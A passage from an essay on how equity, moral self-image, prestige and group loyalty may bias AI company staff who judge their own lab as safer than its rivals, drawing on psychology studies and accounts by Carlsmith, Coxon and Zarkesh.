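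The prospect of donations also gives people outside Anthropic a stake. Pollard reported that nonprofits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money. An AI safety nonprofit may hope for some too, which would give it a conflict of interest when asked whether Anthropic should stop, even if none of its staff own shares.

### What owning shares did to Israeli voters

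People who buy shares differ from people who don't, so comparing their opinions reveals little about the effect of ownership. The best evidence comes from an experiment that gave people shares at random. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of them either Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or a voucher for buying some, worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 got nothing. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

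Israel's left-wing and right-wing parties differed mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart peace talks, and the right was skeptical. Moves toward peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so the participants had a small financial reason to vote for the left.

Of the people Jha and Shayo offered assets, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties and 31.2% for right-wing ones, compared with 24.8% and 35.8% in the group without assets. After adjusting for earlier votes, religion, income and other differences, Jha and Shayo found that the offer raised the left's vote by 5.9 percentage points (p = .011) and lowered the right's by 4.4 points (p = .066). These figures include nearly 200 people who never took up the assets. The sample also had too many centrists, who change their votes more easily. When Jha and Shayo corrected for this, the left gained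 4.3 points and the right lost 5.1.

That is a surprisingly large effect for $50. The participants probably weren't trying to please the researchers, because Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys, and only one person guessed that the study had anything to do with the election.

But the voters don't seem to have voted to protect their own investments. Jha and Shayo sold the experimental assets of about a third of the treatment group just before the election. On a scale where a right-wing vote counts as 0, a centrist vote as 0.5 and a left-wing vote as 1, voters who still had their assets moved 0.038 toward the left, and those whose assets had been sold moved about twice as far. An endowment of $100 also had little more effect than one of $50. And although people with assets became somewhat more optimistic about what peace would do for Israel's economy, they didn't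 expect it to improve their own finances.

Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market drew people's attention to the economic risks of conflict and changed which policies they supported. Participants read more financial news, and the change in their voting intentions persisted a year later. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who checks the share price every morning might likewise become very aware of what a pause would cost, even if she isn't especially greedy. If so, forcing her to sell her shares just before an important safety decision might come too late.

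It is debatable whether this is bias, since the Israeli voters may have learned something true about the cost of conflict. Motivated reasoning is also possible, even among those who no longer had assets, because they had formed their views while they still did. The size of the holding hardly mattered, which is evidence against motivated reasoning, but Jha and Shayo describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and don't rule out that larger stakes would affect votes directly. An AI employee's stake can be tens of thousands of times larger, and it is in a single company whose decisions she may help to make.

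### Should safety staff refuse equity?

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He argued in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic than with it. He made this judgment after taking the job but before owning any Anthropic equity. He also acknowledged that people can give bad justifications of this kind, for example by arguing that AI is coming anyway when they simply want "to be part of the action."

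A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking equity, arguing that someone evaluating Claude should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. Ideally, the commenter said, anyone with influence over risk assessments would also get rid of their other AI investments, but shares in their employer were a much more serious problem because employees had more influence over that company's value.

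An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions. They couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but remained confident. That confidence is weak evidence, because people can know they are biased and still badly underestimate by how much, as the agents who valued E-Settle did.

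The employee's other arguments were better. One was that if money were their motive, they would be putting much more effort into reducing their taxes, which is at least a claim about behavior. But the same employee apparently also wrote that they had spent a lot of time that year on tax and donation planning and on helping colleagues with theirs. So they did give the money a good deal of attention, perhaps mostly because of what it could do for charity.

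The employee also said that refusing equity would barely change their incentives, because their colleagues held far more shares in total and planned to give to similar causes. Even without any equity, they would have "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for Anthropic to succeed. This is a good reason to expect little from one person's refusal. It isn't reassuring about Anthropic as a whole, because the shared interest in the share price extends even to staff who own no equity.

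Finally, the employee thought the people around them biased them far more than equity did, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected someone's views on these questions at least ten times as much. They also listed other pressures, including a stable, high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. The E-Settle experiments give this some support, since agents on a flat fee still favored their own side. But nobody has measured the two effects in AI companies, and the ten-to-one figure is a guess by someone with an interest in the answer. Even if it's right, equity may be the easier problem to fix, because a company can switch to paying people in cash much more easily than it can change their social circles.

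Some commenters cared more about appearances. One thought that being visibly free of conflicts mattered more for Carlsmith than for the employee, because his judgment might one day carry special weight. Another noted that owning shares could make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because the speaker could tell colleagues they would all lose money together. This commenter thought the argument would rarely work on the public, since many people already believe AI companies talk about extinction to attract business.

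Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. It could bias people's judgment, or lead someone who saw the situation clearly to choose money over the good of the world. He thought refusing equity would help a lot, though people might still keep quiet to protect their salaries.

He decided to accept the equity for now. The sum was too large to turn down casually, both because he could donate it and because it would give him security, fund his own projects and help his family. He was open about weighing both selfish and unselfish reasons.

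He was also unsure whether refusing equity would be a good rule for everyone in safety jobs. If safety researchers gave up their shares while the people making models more capable kept theirs, safety work would pay much less, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. Companies could avoid that by paying safety staff the same total in cash, or by paying everyone in cash. Altman's 2015 idea of giving researchers shares unrelated to what they built would have had a similar advantage.

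Carlsmith said he would keep thinking about the equity and might give it up later if his role or the situation changed. But by then he will have spent months or years holding the shares or waiting to receive them, and the conflict of interest could affect that decision too. He did describe the problem publicly before his shares had vested (become fully his), so others can see what he said he would reconsider.

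### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026, after four months at the company. According to Axios' *Scoop*, his first shares would have vested two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

People seldom give up a lot of money for something they don't believe, so Coxon's doing so is good evidence that he was sincere. It also shows that equity doesn't persuade everyone to stay. But sincere people can be wrong about AI risk, and Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the race would force the company to cut corners later. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, which could gain from bad publicity for Anthropic, but this is less of a concern because he criticized both companies.

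One resignation can't show how equity affects the people who stay. Anthropic's employees will provide a better test in 2027, when many of them can sell shares for the first time. If equity has been suppressing their doubts, those who sell most of their shares should become more critical than those who keep them. But employees who already have doubts might sell first, and views formed over years could easily persist after the shares are sold, as seems to have happened among the Israeli voters.

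Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from ever criticizing the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity. Some agreements prohibited them from revealing that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

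Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that the provision embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. OpenAI soon dropped the provision and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic had also used such agreements with some departing staff. In July 2024 one of its founders said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

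Someone who keeps quiet to protect their shares isn't necessarily biased, since the shares may not have changed what they believe. But their silence can mislead other people. In early 2024, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticized OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that most had left happy.

### Brockman's diary

Financial motives seldom appear in writing, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public parts of Greg Brockman's private diary. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company and how much control Musk should have, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial in 2026, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion.

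A private diary is better evidence of motive than a press release, and this entry shows that Brockman was thinking about becoming very rich while he helped decide what OpenAI should become. It doesn't show that money decided the matter. OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations seemed likely to pay for, a good reason to create a for-profit company even if Brockman had wanted no money for himself. Musk, already a billionaire, had also supported a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it. In another entry that autumn, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk, so he was thinking about ethics as well as money.

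The trial didn't settle which of these mattered most. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The decision therefore didn't resolve whether OpenAI's leaders had acted for money.

Equity is a weaker explanation for Altman's belief that OpenAI is the lesser evil. In 2023 he told the US Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, though he had investments in other companies that could benefit from its success. He had been making the lesser-evil argument since 2015, when OpenAI was only an idea for a nonprofit and had no shares.

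## Moral self-image, prestige and the choice of yardstick

Even without shares, Altman benefited from the lesser-evil argument, because it cast him as one of the people looking after humanity. Most people like to think of themselves as good, and psychologists have measured for decades how this affects the way people compare themselves with others.

### Why almost everyone feels more honest than average

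The *better-than-average effect* is the tendency to rate one's own abilities and character above those of an average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 124 articles with about 965,000 participants, though five studies supplied about 920,000 of them. The average effect was 0.78 standard deviations, which means that roughly 78% of people rate themselves above average if their answers follow a bell curve.

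People who rate themselves above others seem to believe it and not just be boasting. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outrank others, and one in which paying people for accurate self-assessments did not eliminate the bias.

The effect is usually strongest for moral traits. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016) cites research in which even violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people outside prison. But a gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others can be rational. People know much more about themselves than about strangers, so it makes sense to give the average person a cautious score near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay worked out how much of the gap this could justify.

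Participants from an online job marketplace rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits, and also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits were moral (such as "honest" and "manipulative"), ten concerned competence and drive, and ten concerned sociability. The main analysis used the answers of 270 people.

The method treats a person's self-rating as evidence about everyone else, since most people are fairly typical. This evidence is better when people describe themselves similarly. Self-descriptions were very similar on moral traits, where the best guess about the average person was 0.85 times one's own rating, plus 0.61. Someone who rated her own honesty 6 should have rated the average person's about 5.7. Self-descriptions varied more on sociability, so a 6 for warmth justified a guess of only 4.9. On average, participants rated their own honesty 5.93 and the average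 person's 4.44.

Tappin and McKay then reversed the formula to calculate the self-ratings that would have justified each participant's judgment of the average person. They measured self-praise by how steeply ratings rose with a trait's desirability, and split the gap between self and others into two parts.

| Traits | Total gap | Justified part | Unjustified part | People with some unjustified self-praise |
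|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Competence and drive | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 50% |

(To judge by the averages they report, they added a constant in the backwards formula where they should have subtracted it. This doesn't change the table, because it moves all the ratings for a type of trait by the same amount.)

Almost none of the gap between how moral participants rated themselves and how moral they rated others was justified. Nearly all of them described themselves as honest and fair but didn't infer that other people were probably much the same. The method can't show whether participants overrated themselves or underrated others, because nobody checked how honest they were.

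Underrating strangers may be sensible, because trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. An Anthropic employee could reason the same way about xAI, since it would be worse to assume that a reckless rival is careful than that a careful one is reckless. That is a decent argument for preparing for the worst, but it isn't evidence that xAI is reckless.

### Predicting one's own good conduct

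Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, checked people's opinions of themselves against their behavior. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, summarizes the results. Before a charity flower sale, students expected 56% of their peers to buy a daffodil, and 83% said they would buy one themselves. Only 43% did. In a game that let players cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% predicted that they would cooperate and thought 64% of others would; 61% did. People predicted others' behavior quite well but were much too optimistic about their own.

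A later experiment suggests a reason. Students understood fairly well how social pressure affects other people, but didn't think it applied to them. They imagined seeing a research assistant spill a box of jigsaw pieces, and said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected being in a group to reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, being in a group reduced helping from 50% to 23%.

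Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build AI safely, which is a prediction of this kind. An employee deciding how much to trust it could start by estimating how likely OpenAI would be to stop in the same position, with the same investors and competitors. Dunning recommends roughly this approach to individuals. This estimate would be too low for a company that really is unusually principled, so she should adjust it if she can point to something specific that would make Anthropic behave differently, such as the trustees who can appoint most of its board.

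People who feel morally superior don't seem to behave better either. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay had people play games for real money and found no link between how superior they felt and how fair or trustworthy they were. Expertise in ethics may not help much, as Hagendorff cites research in which ethics professors behaved no better than people who don't study ethics. A lab whose staff think hard about AI safety may well be safer than one without such people, but their seriousness doesn't guarantee that they would behave well under pressure.

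The daffodil experiment suggests that people mainly overrate themselves, but the trait ratings could equally come from underrating others. Staff at an AI company who made the first mistake would think their company more careful than it is, and those who made the second would think its rivals less careful than they are. Either mistake would lead staff to overestimate the difference between their company and its rivals.

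### From individuals to companies

Most of this research compares individuals with an average person, and the lesser-evil claim compares organizations. The evidence about organizations is thinner.

*Believing that everyone else is less ethical*, a 1990 paper, reports that business researchers have repeatedly found that people think they are far more ethical than their co-workers, their superiors and managers at other firms. The paper found the same pattern in undergraduates. *Does believing that everyone else is less ethical have an impact* asked students and practicing accountants how they and others would respond to ten ethical scenarios. Participants of every age, gender and work status thought they would act far more ethically than others. According to the 1990 paper, a manager who thinks everyone else is unscrupulous may decide that she has to behave badly to succeed, and if her competitors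 reason the same way, they all end up behaving badly.

These studies mostly compare individuals with other individuals, and people who think highly of themselves don't necessarily think highly of their employer. Among managers and staff at one hospital, those who considered themselves more ethical than others tended to think less of the hospital's ethics, perhaps because an organization is mostly made up of other people. An OpenAI researcher who thinks very highly of her own integrity could therefore become one of the company's harsher critics.

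Research on computer security comes closer to the comparison AI developers make between themselves and their rivals. *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) surveyed information systems executives and found that they were too optimistic about their own exposure to security threats, especially when they compared themselves with more distant organizations that shared less information with them. *Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks* (Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann, 2013) found that cloud companies significantly underestimated the risks to their own services, largely because they overestimated how much control they had. This optimism also made them less inclined to take precautions.

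In a larger survey by the consulting firm PwC, 43% of 9,600 senior executives said their organization had an effective security strategy and was carrying it out proactively. As eWeek reported, PwC concluded from their other answers that only 13% deserved that confidence. PwC sells security advice, so it gains if executives think they need more of it. PwC also did not ask about competitors, and a company can be overconfident about its security and still be safer than its rivals.

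Some of the optimism might come from incomplete information rather than vanity. Moore and Small (2007) argue that people have better information about themselves than about others, which leads them to think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. Accurate information about other people's performance weakens both effects. A Google DeepMind employee sits in her own company's safety meetings but never sees Meta's, so she may believe her colleagues are unusually conscientious just because she has watched them being conscientious.

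This explanation works better for some judgments than for others. Staff who think it is easy to take safety seriously should overrate their company's commitment to it. But many of them think very advanced AI is extremely hard to control, and if they judge their own company's progress to be poor, the same reasoning should lead them to suspect that rivals are doing better. Someone who says that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but that her company will do it more safely than anyone else, needs another reason for the second belief. Her rivals' published safety work might give her a good one.

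### How every company can come first

In a College Board survey in the 1970s, about a million American high school students rated themselves against their peers. Sixty percent put themselves above the median in athletic ability. The same share put themselves in the top 10% for getting along with others, and 25% put themselves in the top 1%.

*Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 2012; first published 1989) explains such results by the vagueness of the trait. A student who listens well can count listening as the essence of getting along with people, and a student who tells good jokes can count humor. Each may be above average by her own definition. When the definition was clear, as with punctuality, people showed no noticeable bias. In another experiment, people who had to use criteria listed by someone else rated themselves lower.

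People are somewhat aware of this. Drivers, for instance, expect others to rate their driving lower than they rate it themselves, apparently because they realize that others have a different idea of good driving, though they still prefer their own idea.

People can also change their definitions to suit a favorite. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to choose a police chief from a man and a woman, one of whom was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants gave more weight to whichever strengths the man had, without claiming that he had more of either quality. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

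"Responsible" is at least as vague as "good with people," and the five developers define it differently.

- **OpenAI** treats gradual public release as a safety measure, because people discover a model's dangers by using it. It made this case in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which it updated the next month, lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI's remain more protective.
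- **Anthropic** emphasizes safety research at the frontier and its influence on other companies, the strategy that Amodei defended in 2026. It also ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it applied a stricter set to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological and other weapons.
- **Google DeepMind** stresses anticipating severe harms before they happen. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on people who misuse AI and on systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions.
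- **Meta** puts more weight on who gets to use the technology. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a very powerful AI for their own purposes, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct it centrally.
- **xAI** gives a special place to truthfulness. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used honesty as a measure of whether people could keep control of a model. The limit it set was that the model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

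An Anthropic engineer may object that Meta has published models that nobody can ever withdraw, while a Meta engineer may object that Anthropic keeps a very powerful technology under the control of a few people. Both can sincerely rank their own employer as the better one without getting any facts wrong.

These standards aren't equally good, though. If the main danger is that AI escapes human control, wide access won't prevent it, and a model that lies 40% of the time under pressure would be alarming even though it meets xAI's limit. If the main danger is that a small group seizes power, Anthropic's safety research could make the problem worse by giving that group a more obedient system. Which company is the lesser evil therefore depends partly on which danger matters most, and staff at each company have probably heard the arguments for their own answer far more often than the arguments for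 other answers.

A company doing well by its own standard is weak evidence of bias, because people who care about safety research start companies that do a lot of it. A standard that changes when the company's interests change is more suspicious. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and in February 2025 it dropped that promise from its AI principles. Google said that global competition in AI had intensified and that democracies should lead. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openly published models would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

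Both explanations could be correct, and people ought to change their standards when they learn something. But both changes gave the company more freedom to do things that could make money. OpenAI's retreat from openness is harder to interpret, because Sutskever had already proposed it in January 2016, which counts against the idea that OpenAI invented the reason afterwards.

The experiment with other people's criteria would be easy to repeat at AI companies. Staff at Meta and Anthropic could each grade their own company by the other's standards. A company that still came first by its rivals' standards would have a much stronger claim to be the careful one.

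### Prestige without shares

Working at a frontier developer brings prestige that doesn't depend on the share price. Governments ask employees for advice, journalists want to talk to them, and other researchers read what they publish. A reputation for being careful adds moral standing, so they can be admired as responsible as well as brilliant. Carlsmith and the Anthropic employee who defended owning equity both acknowledged that attractions like these can bias people.

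A policy researcher at Google DeepMind who owns no Alphabet shares still has a personal stake in whether the lab is making the world more dangerous. If she concludes that it is, she can leave and lose the work, the influence and perhaps some of her friends, or stay and stop thinking of herself as one of the people preventing a disaster. Either way, she has to accept that she may have spent several years making things worse. An employee who worries about her shares can eventually sell them, but this researcher can't change what she has already done.

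Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, tested whether a threat to self-esteem changes people's standards when no money is involved. They told half of 32 students that they would play a therapist in front of others, and the rest that they would just watch. While waiting, all of them read about a successful therapist called Beth and rated how much various facts about her had contributed to her success. For example, she was tall, was the youngest child in her family, and had good grades. The students who expected to play the therapist gave more weight to the characteristics they shared with Beth, while the observers did not.

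That result is fragile, since it comes from only 32 students and has a p-value just under .04. But in two further experiments with similar results, people who had just failed an intellectual test came up with more flattering theories of what makes a marriage succeed, and thought better of people who resembled them. Zell and colleagues also describe an experiment in which negative feedback about people's intelligence increased the better-than-average effect.

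If AI researchers react the same way, criticism could make them more attached to a standard by which they look good. An Anthropic employee who reads that other researchers think her company is the most likely to get everyone killed might become more convinced that the quality of a company's safety research matters most. She might be right, but she would have more reason to trust that conclusion if she had reached it before reading the criticism.

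The evidence on moral self-image is less clear. In Tappin and McKay's data, people with more unjustified moral superiority didn't have higher self-esteem (the correlation was −.02), but people with more unjustified self-praise about competence and sociability did. People may therefore believe they are morally superior because they are bad at imagining that strangers have consciences too, rather than because the belief makes them feel good. If so, prestige would bias an engineer's view of her company's competence more than her view of its ethics, and the lesser-evil claim relies on both.

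The desire for prestige can also make companies safer. A company that wants to be seen as careful has a reason to publish its safety tests, hire good safety researchers and avoid embarrassing accidents. That incentive is weaker for decisions outsiders can't see, such as whether managers give a worried team another three weeks of testing.

Critics of the AI companies have reputations to protect as well. Someone who has become well known for warning that OpenAI is reckless would find it awkward to say that its safety work was rather good. Critics can also pick a convenient standard, such as whether a company has stopped building frontier AI altogether, which every frontier developer fails by definition. That may still be the right standard, but nobody can use it to work out which of the five is the most careful.

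## Group loyalty and the reading of rivals' motives

The lesser-evil claim is a comparison, so people can support it by thinking badly of rivals as easily as by thinking well of themselves. The invented company A is again an example. Its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 20.6% because it made its rivals hurry. If the chance without A had been 40%, and the hurry had added the same three percentage points to the rivals' figure, A's entry would have lowered the total to 34.6%. Under these assumptions, A's entry lowers the total whenever the chance without A is above 22%. An employee who wants a clear conscience can therefore get one by thinking slightly worse of A's rivals, without changing her view of A.

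### Why each side thinks the other acts from hatred

Waytz, Young and Ginges surveyed 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians for *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014). They found that people think their own group fights mainly out of love for its members and the other group mainly out of hatred, a pattern they call *motive attribution asymmetry*.

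In the first of the five studies, according to The Week's *Love and hate in Israel and Palestine*, 285 Americans rated the parties' motives on seven-point scales. Love meant empathy, compassion and kindness, and hate meant dislike, indifference or hatred. Supporters of both parties thought their own side was driven more by love and the other side more by hate, and Waytz and colleagues found no sign that one party's supporters showed this tendency more than the other's. The best reason to call it a bias is that both sides show it, since Republicans can't be fighting mainly out of love, as they believe, and also mainly out of hate, as Democrats believe.

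Young's explanation, as reported by Boston College, is that people often see members of their own group caring for one another but see their rivals only during heated conflict. They can therefore think badly of the other side without wanting to. Similarly, an OpenAI researcher knows Anthropic mostly through its advertising, its lobbying and its attempts to hire her friends.

The Israelis who showed more of this bias were less willing to negotiate or to vote for a compromise. In another study, Waytz and colleagues offered Americans money for accuracy, which reduced the bias. Participants also became more optimistic about reconciliation. According to Medical Xpress' *Studies suggest participants in group conflicts misunderstand opponent's motives* (2014), they earned a small reward if their guess matched the average description that opponents gave of their own motives. But people tend to describe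 their own motives generously, so a Democrat could earn the reward by predicting Republicans' description without believing it.

AI companies usually accuse each other of greed, recklessness or wanting too much power, and seldom of hatred. Nobody has tested whether the same asymmetry applies to these more common accusations. The effect may also be weaker between AI companies, because researchers move between OpenAI and Anthropic much more easily than people switch sides in a war.

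### The same proposal from an opponent

*Reactive devaluation* means thinking less of a concession because an opponent offers it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it after a series of studies at Stanford. In the 1980s, their research group asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

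Some of that drop is sensible. Most pedestrians know very little about missiles, and Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that would badly weaken the Soviet Union, so knowing that he proposed the plan was useful for judging it. Ross and Stillinger's other well-known study is harder to explain this way. Stanford students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, and the researchers showed them two compromises. Students tended to see whichever one the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession, even though the university was their opponent in both cases.

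Using real peace plans, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* that Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the next study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also considered a proposal from their own government, which was dovish at the time, relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. People can therefore treat a faction on their own side as the opponent. For example, a safety researcher at Meta may distrust a proposal from Meta's product managers more than one from Google DeepMind.

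A third study looked at how people interpret the terms of a proposal. Readers may understand the same clause differently depending on who they think wrote it, and AI safety commitments are often vague enough for this to happen. If a company promises to delay a model until its safeguards are "adequate," an employee may assume that her own company will hold to a real standard, but that a rival would call whatever safeguards it had ready by the launch date adequate.

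This experiment would be easy to run at AI companies. Researchers could show staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a little-known safety commitment, tell half of them it came from OpenAI and the other half it came from Anthropic, and ask how much it would reduce risk. To separate bias from reasonable inference, they should also ask people who work for neither company. If outsiders trust the Anthropic version slightly more and Anthropic's staff trust it much more, the difference between those gaps would roughly measure the effect of loyalty, though part of it could arise because people who already trusted Anthropic were more likely to join.

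### Wrongdoing on the company's behalf

Loyalty can affect behavior as well as opinions. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) asked employees whether they would do things such as exaggerate the quality of their company's products or hide damaging information from the public to help the company. Employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing, mainly if they also believed strongly in returning favors. This suggests that some of them expected the company to return the favor, so their motives weren't purely selfless.

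Chen, Chen and Sheldon reported three studies from China and the United States in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (2016). Employees who identified with their organization were more willing to do wrong for it, apparently because they found it easier to set their usual moral standards aside. The link was stronger when they thought their industry was very competitive.

Both papers rely largely on what people say they have done or would do, and most of the data can't show that loyalty caused the willingness (one of the three later studies was an experiment with hypothetical scenarios). But the same thing could plausibly happen at a frontier developer. An OpenAI employee might leave an embarrassing test result out of a public report because Anthropic would use it to recruit her colleagues. She gains nothing herself, and if she believes the world is safer with OpenAI ahead, she may consider the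 omission a small sacrifice for a good cause.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built its internal research infrastructure. He left around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed inside account so far of how the lesser-evil claim might distort judgment.

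He starts by assuming that everyone means well. He thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. In his view, the trouble comes from this altruism, because if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar was for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

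Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Then it decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to favor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. He also thinks two safety policies gave way to competitive pressure, one of them a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

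Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. He writes that the more charitable Anthropic becomes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds." The same reasoning applies to company A, where an employee who lowers her estimate of the rivals' danger from 40% to 20% has to conclude that her own employer is making things worse.

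He writes that individuals have the same incentive, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He found that possibility harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns. Being surrounded by intelligent, well-intentioned people with the same biases made his own harder to notice, and he says he didn't fully appreciate his motivated reasoning until he left.

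He thinks Anthropic's overall effect has been negative. He believes it accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who he says trained on its models' outputs. He also thinks its hawkish views of competitors and of China have held back cooperation. But he gives it a lot of credit for publishing valuable safety research, setting precedents for transparency, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. More recently, he notes, the company brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

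Zarkesh doesn't conclude that Anthropic should close. He thinks the case for its existence no longer needs to rest on a pessimistic view of its competitors, because it is now in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops. This is more consistent than it sounds, because leaving the race now wouldn't undo the acceleration Anthropic has already caused, so whether it should leave is a separate question from whether it should have entered. But a company that stays for its influence still has to show that the influence outweighs any further acceleration it causes.

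### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Zarkesh's main example is a disclosure OpenAI made on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average −ln *p* over the whole text, and raise *e* to that average. The average itself, called the log-perplexity, is what companies try to reduce in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

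OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki acknowledged that the published figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

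Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He concedes that OpenAI may believe a perplexity-based limit would favor it, and says we should expect every lab's preferences about regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree. Pretraining loss is also only a rough indicator of harm, since it leaves out later training and safeguards. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to almost any mechanism, and may be unable to tell which of them come from its competitive position.

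There is some reason to suspect that the measure suits OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. A company that can improve its products that much without better pretraining might not mind a limit on pretraining. But OpenAI's pretraining has been improving very quickly in 2026, so a limit now could set it back a lot. Mowshowitz also warns that different models split text into tokens differently, so scores are hard to compare between companies.

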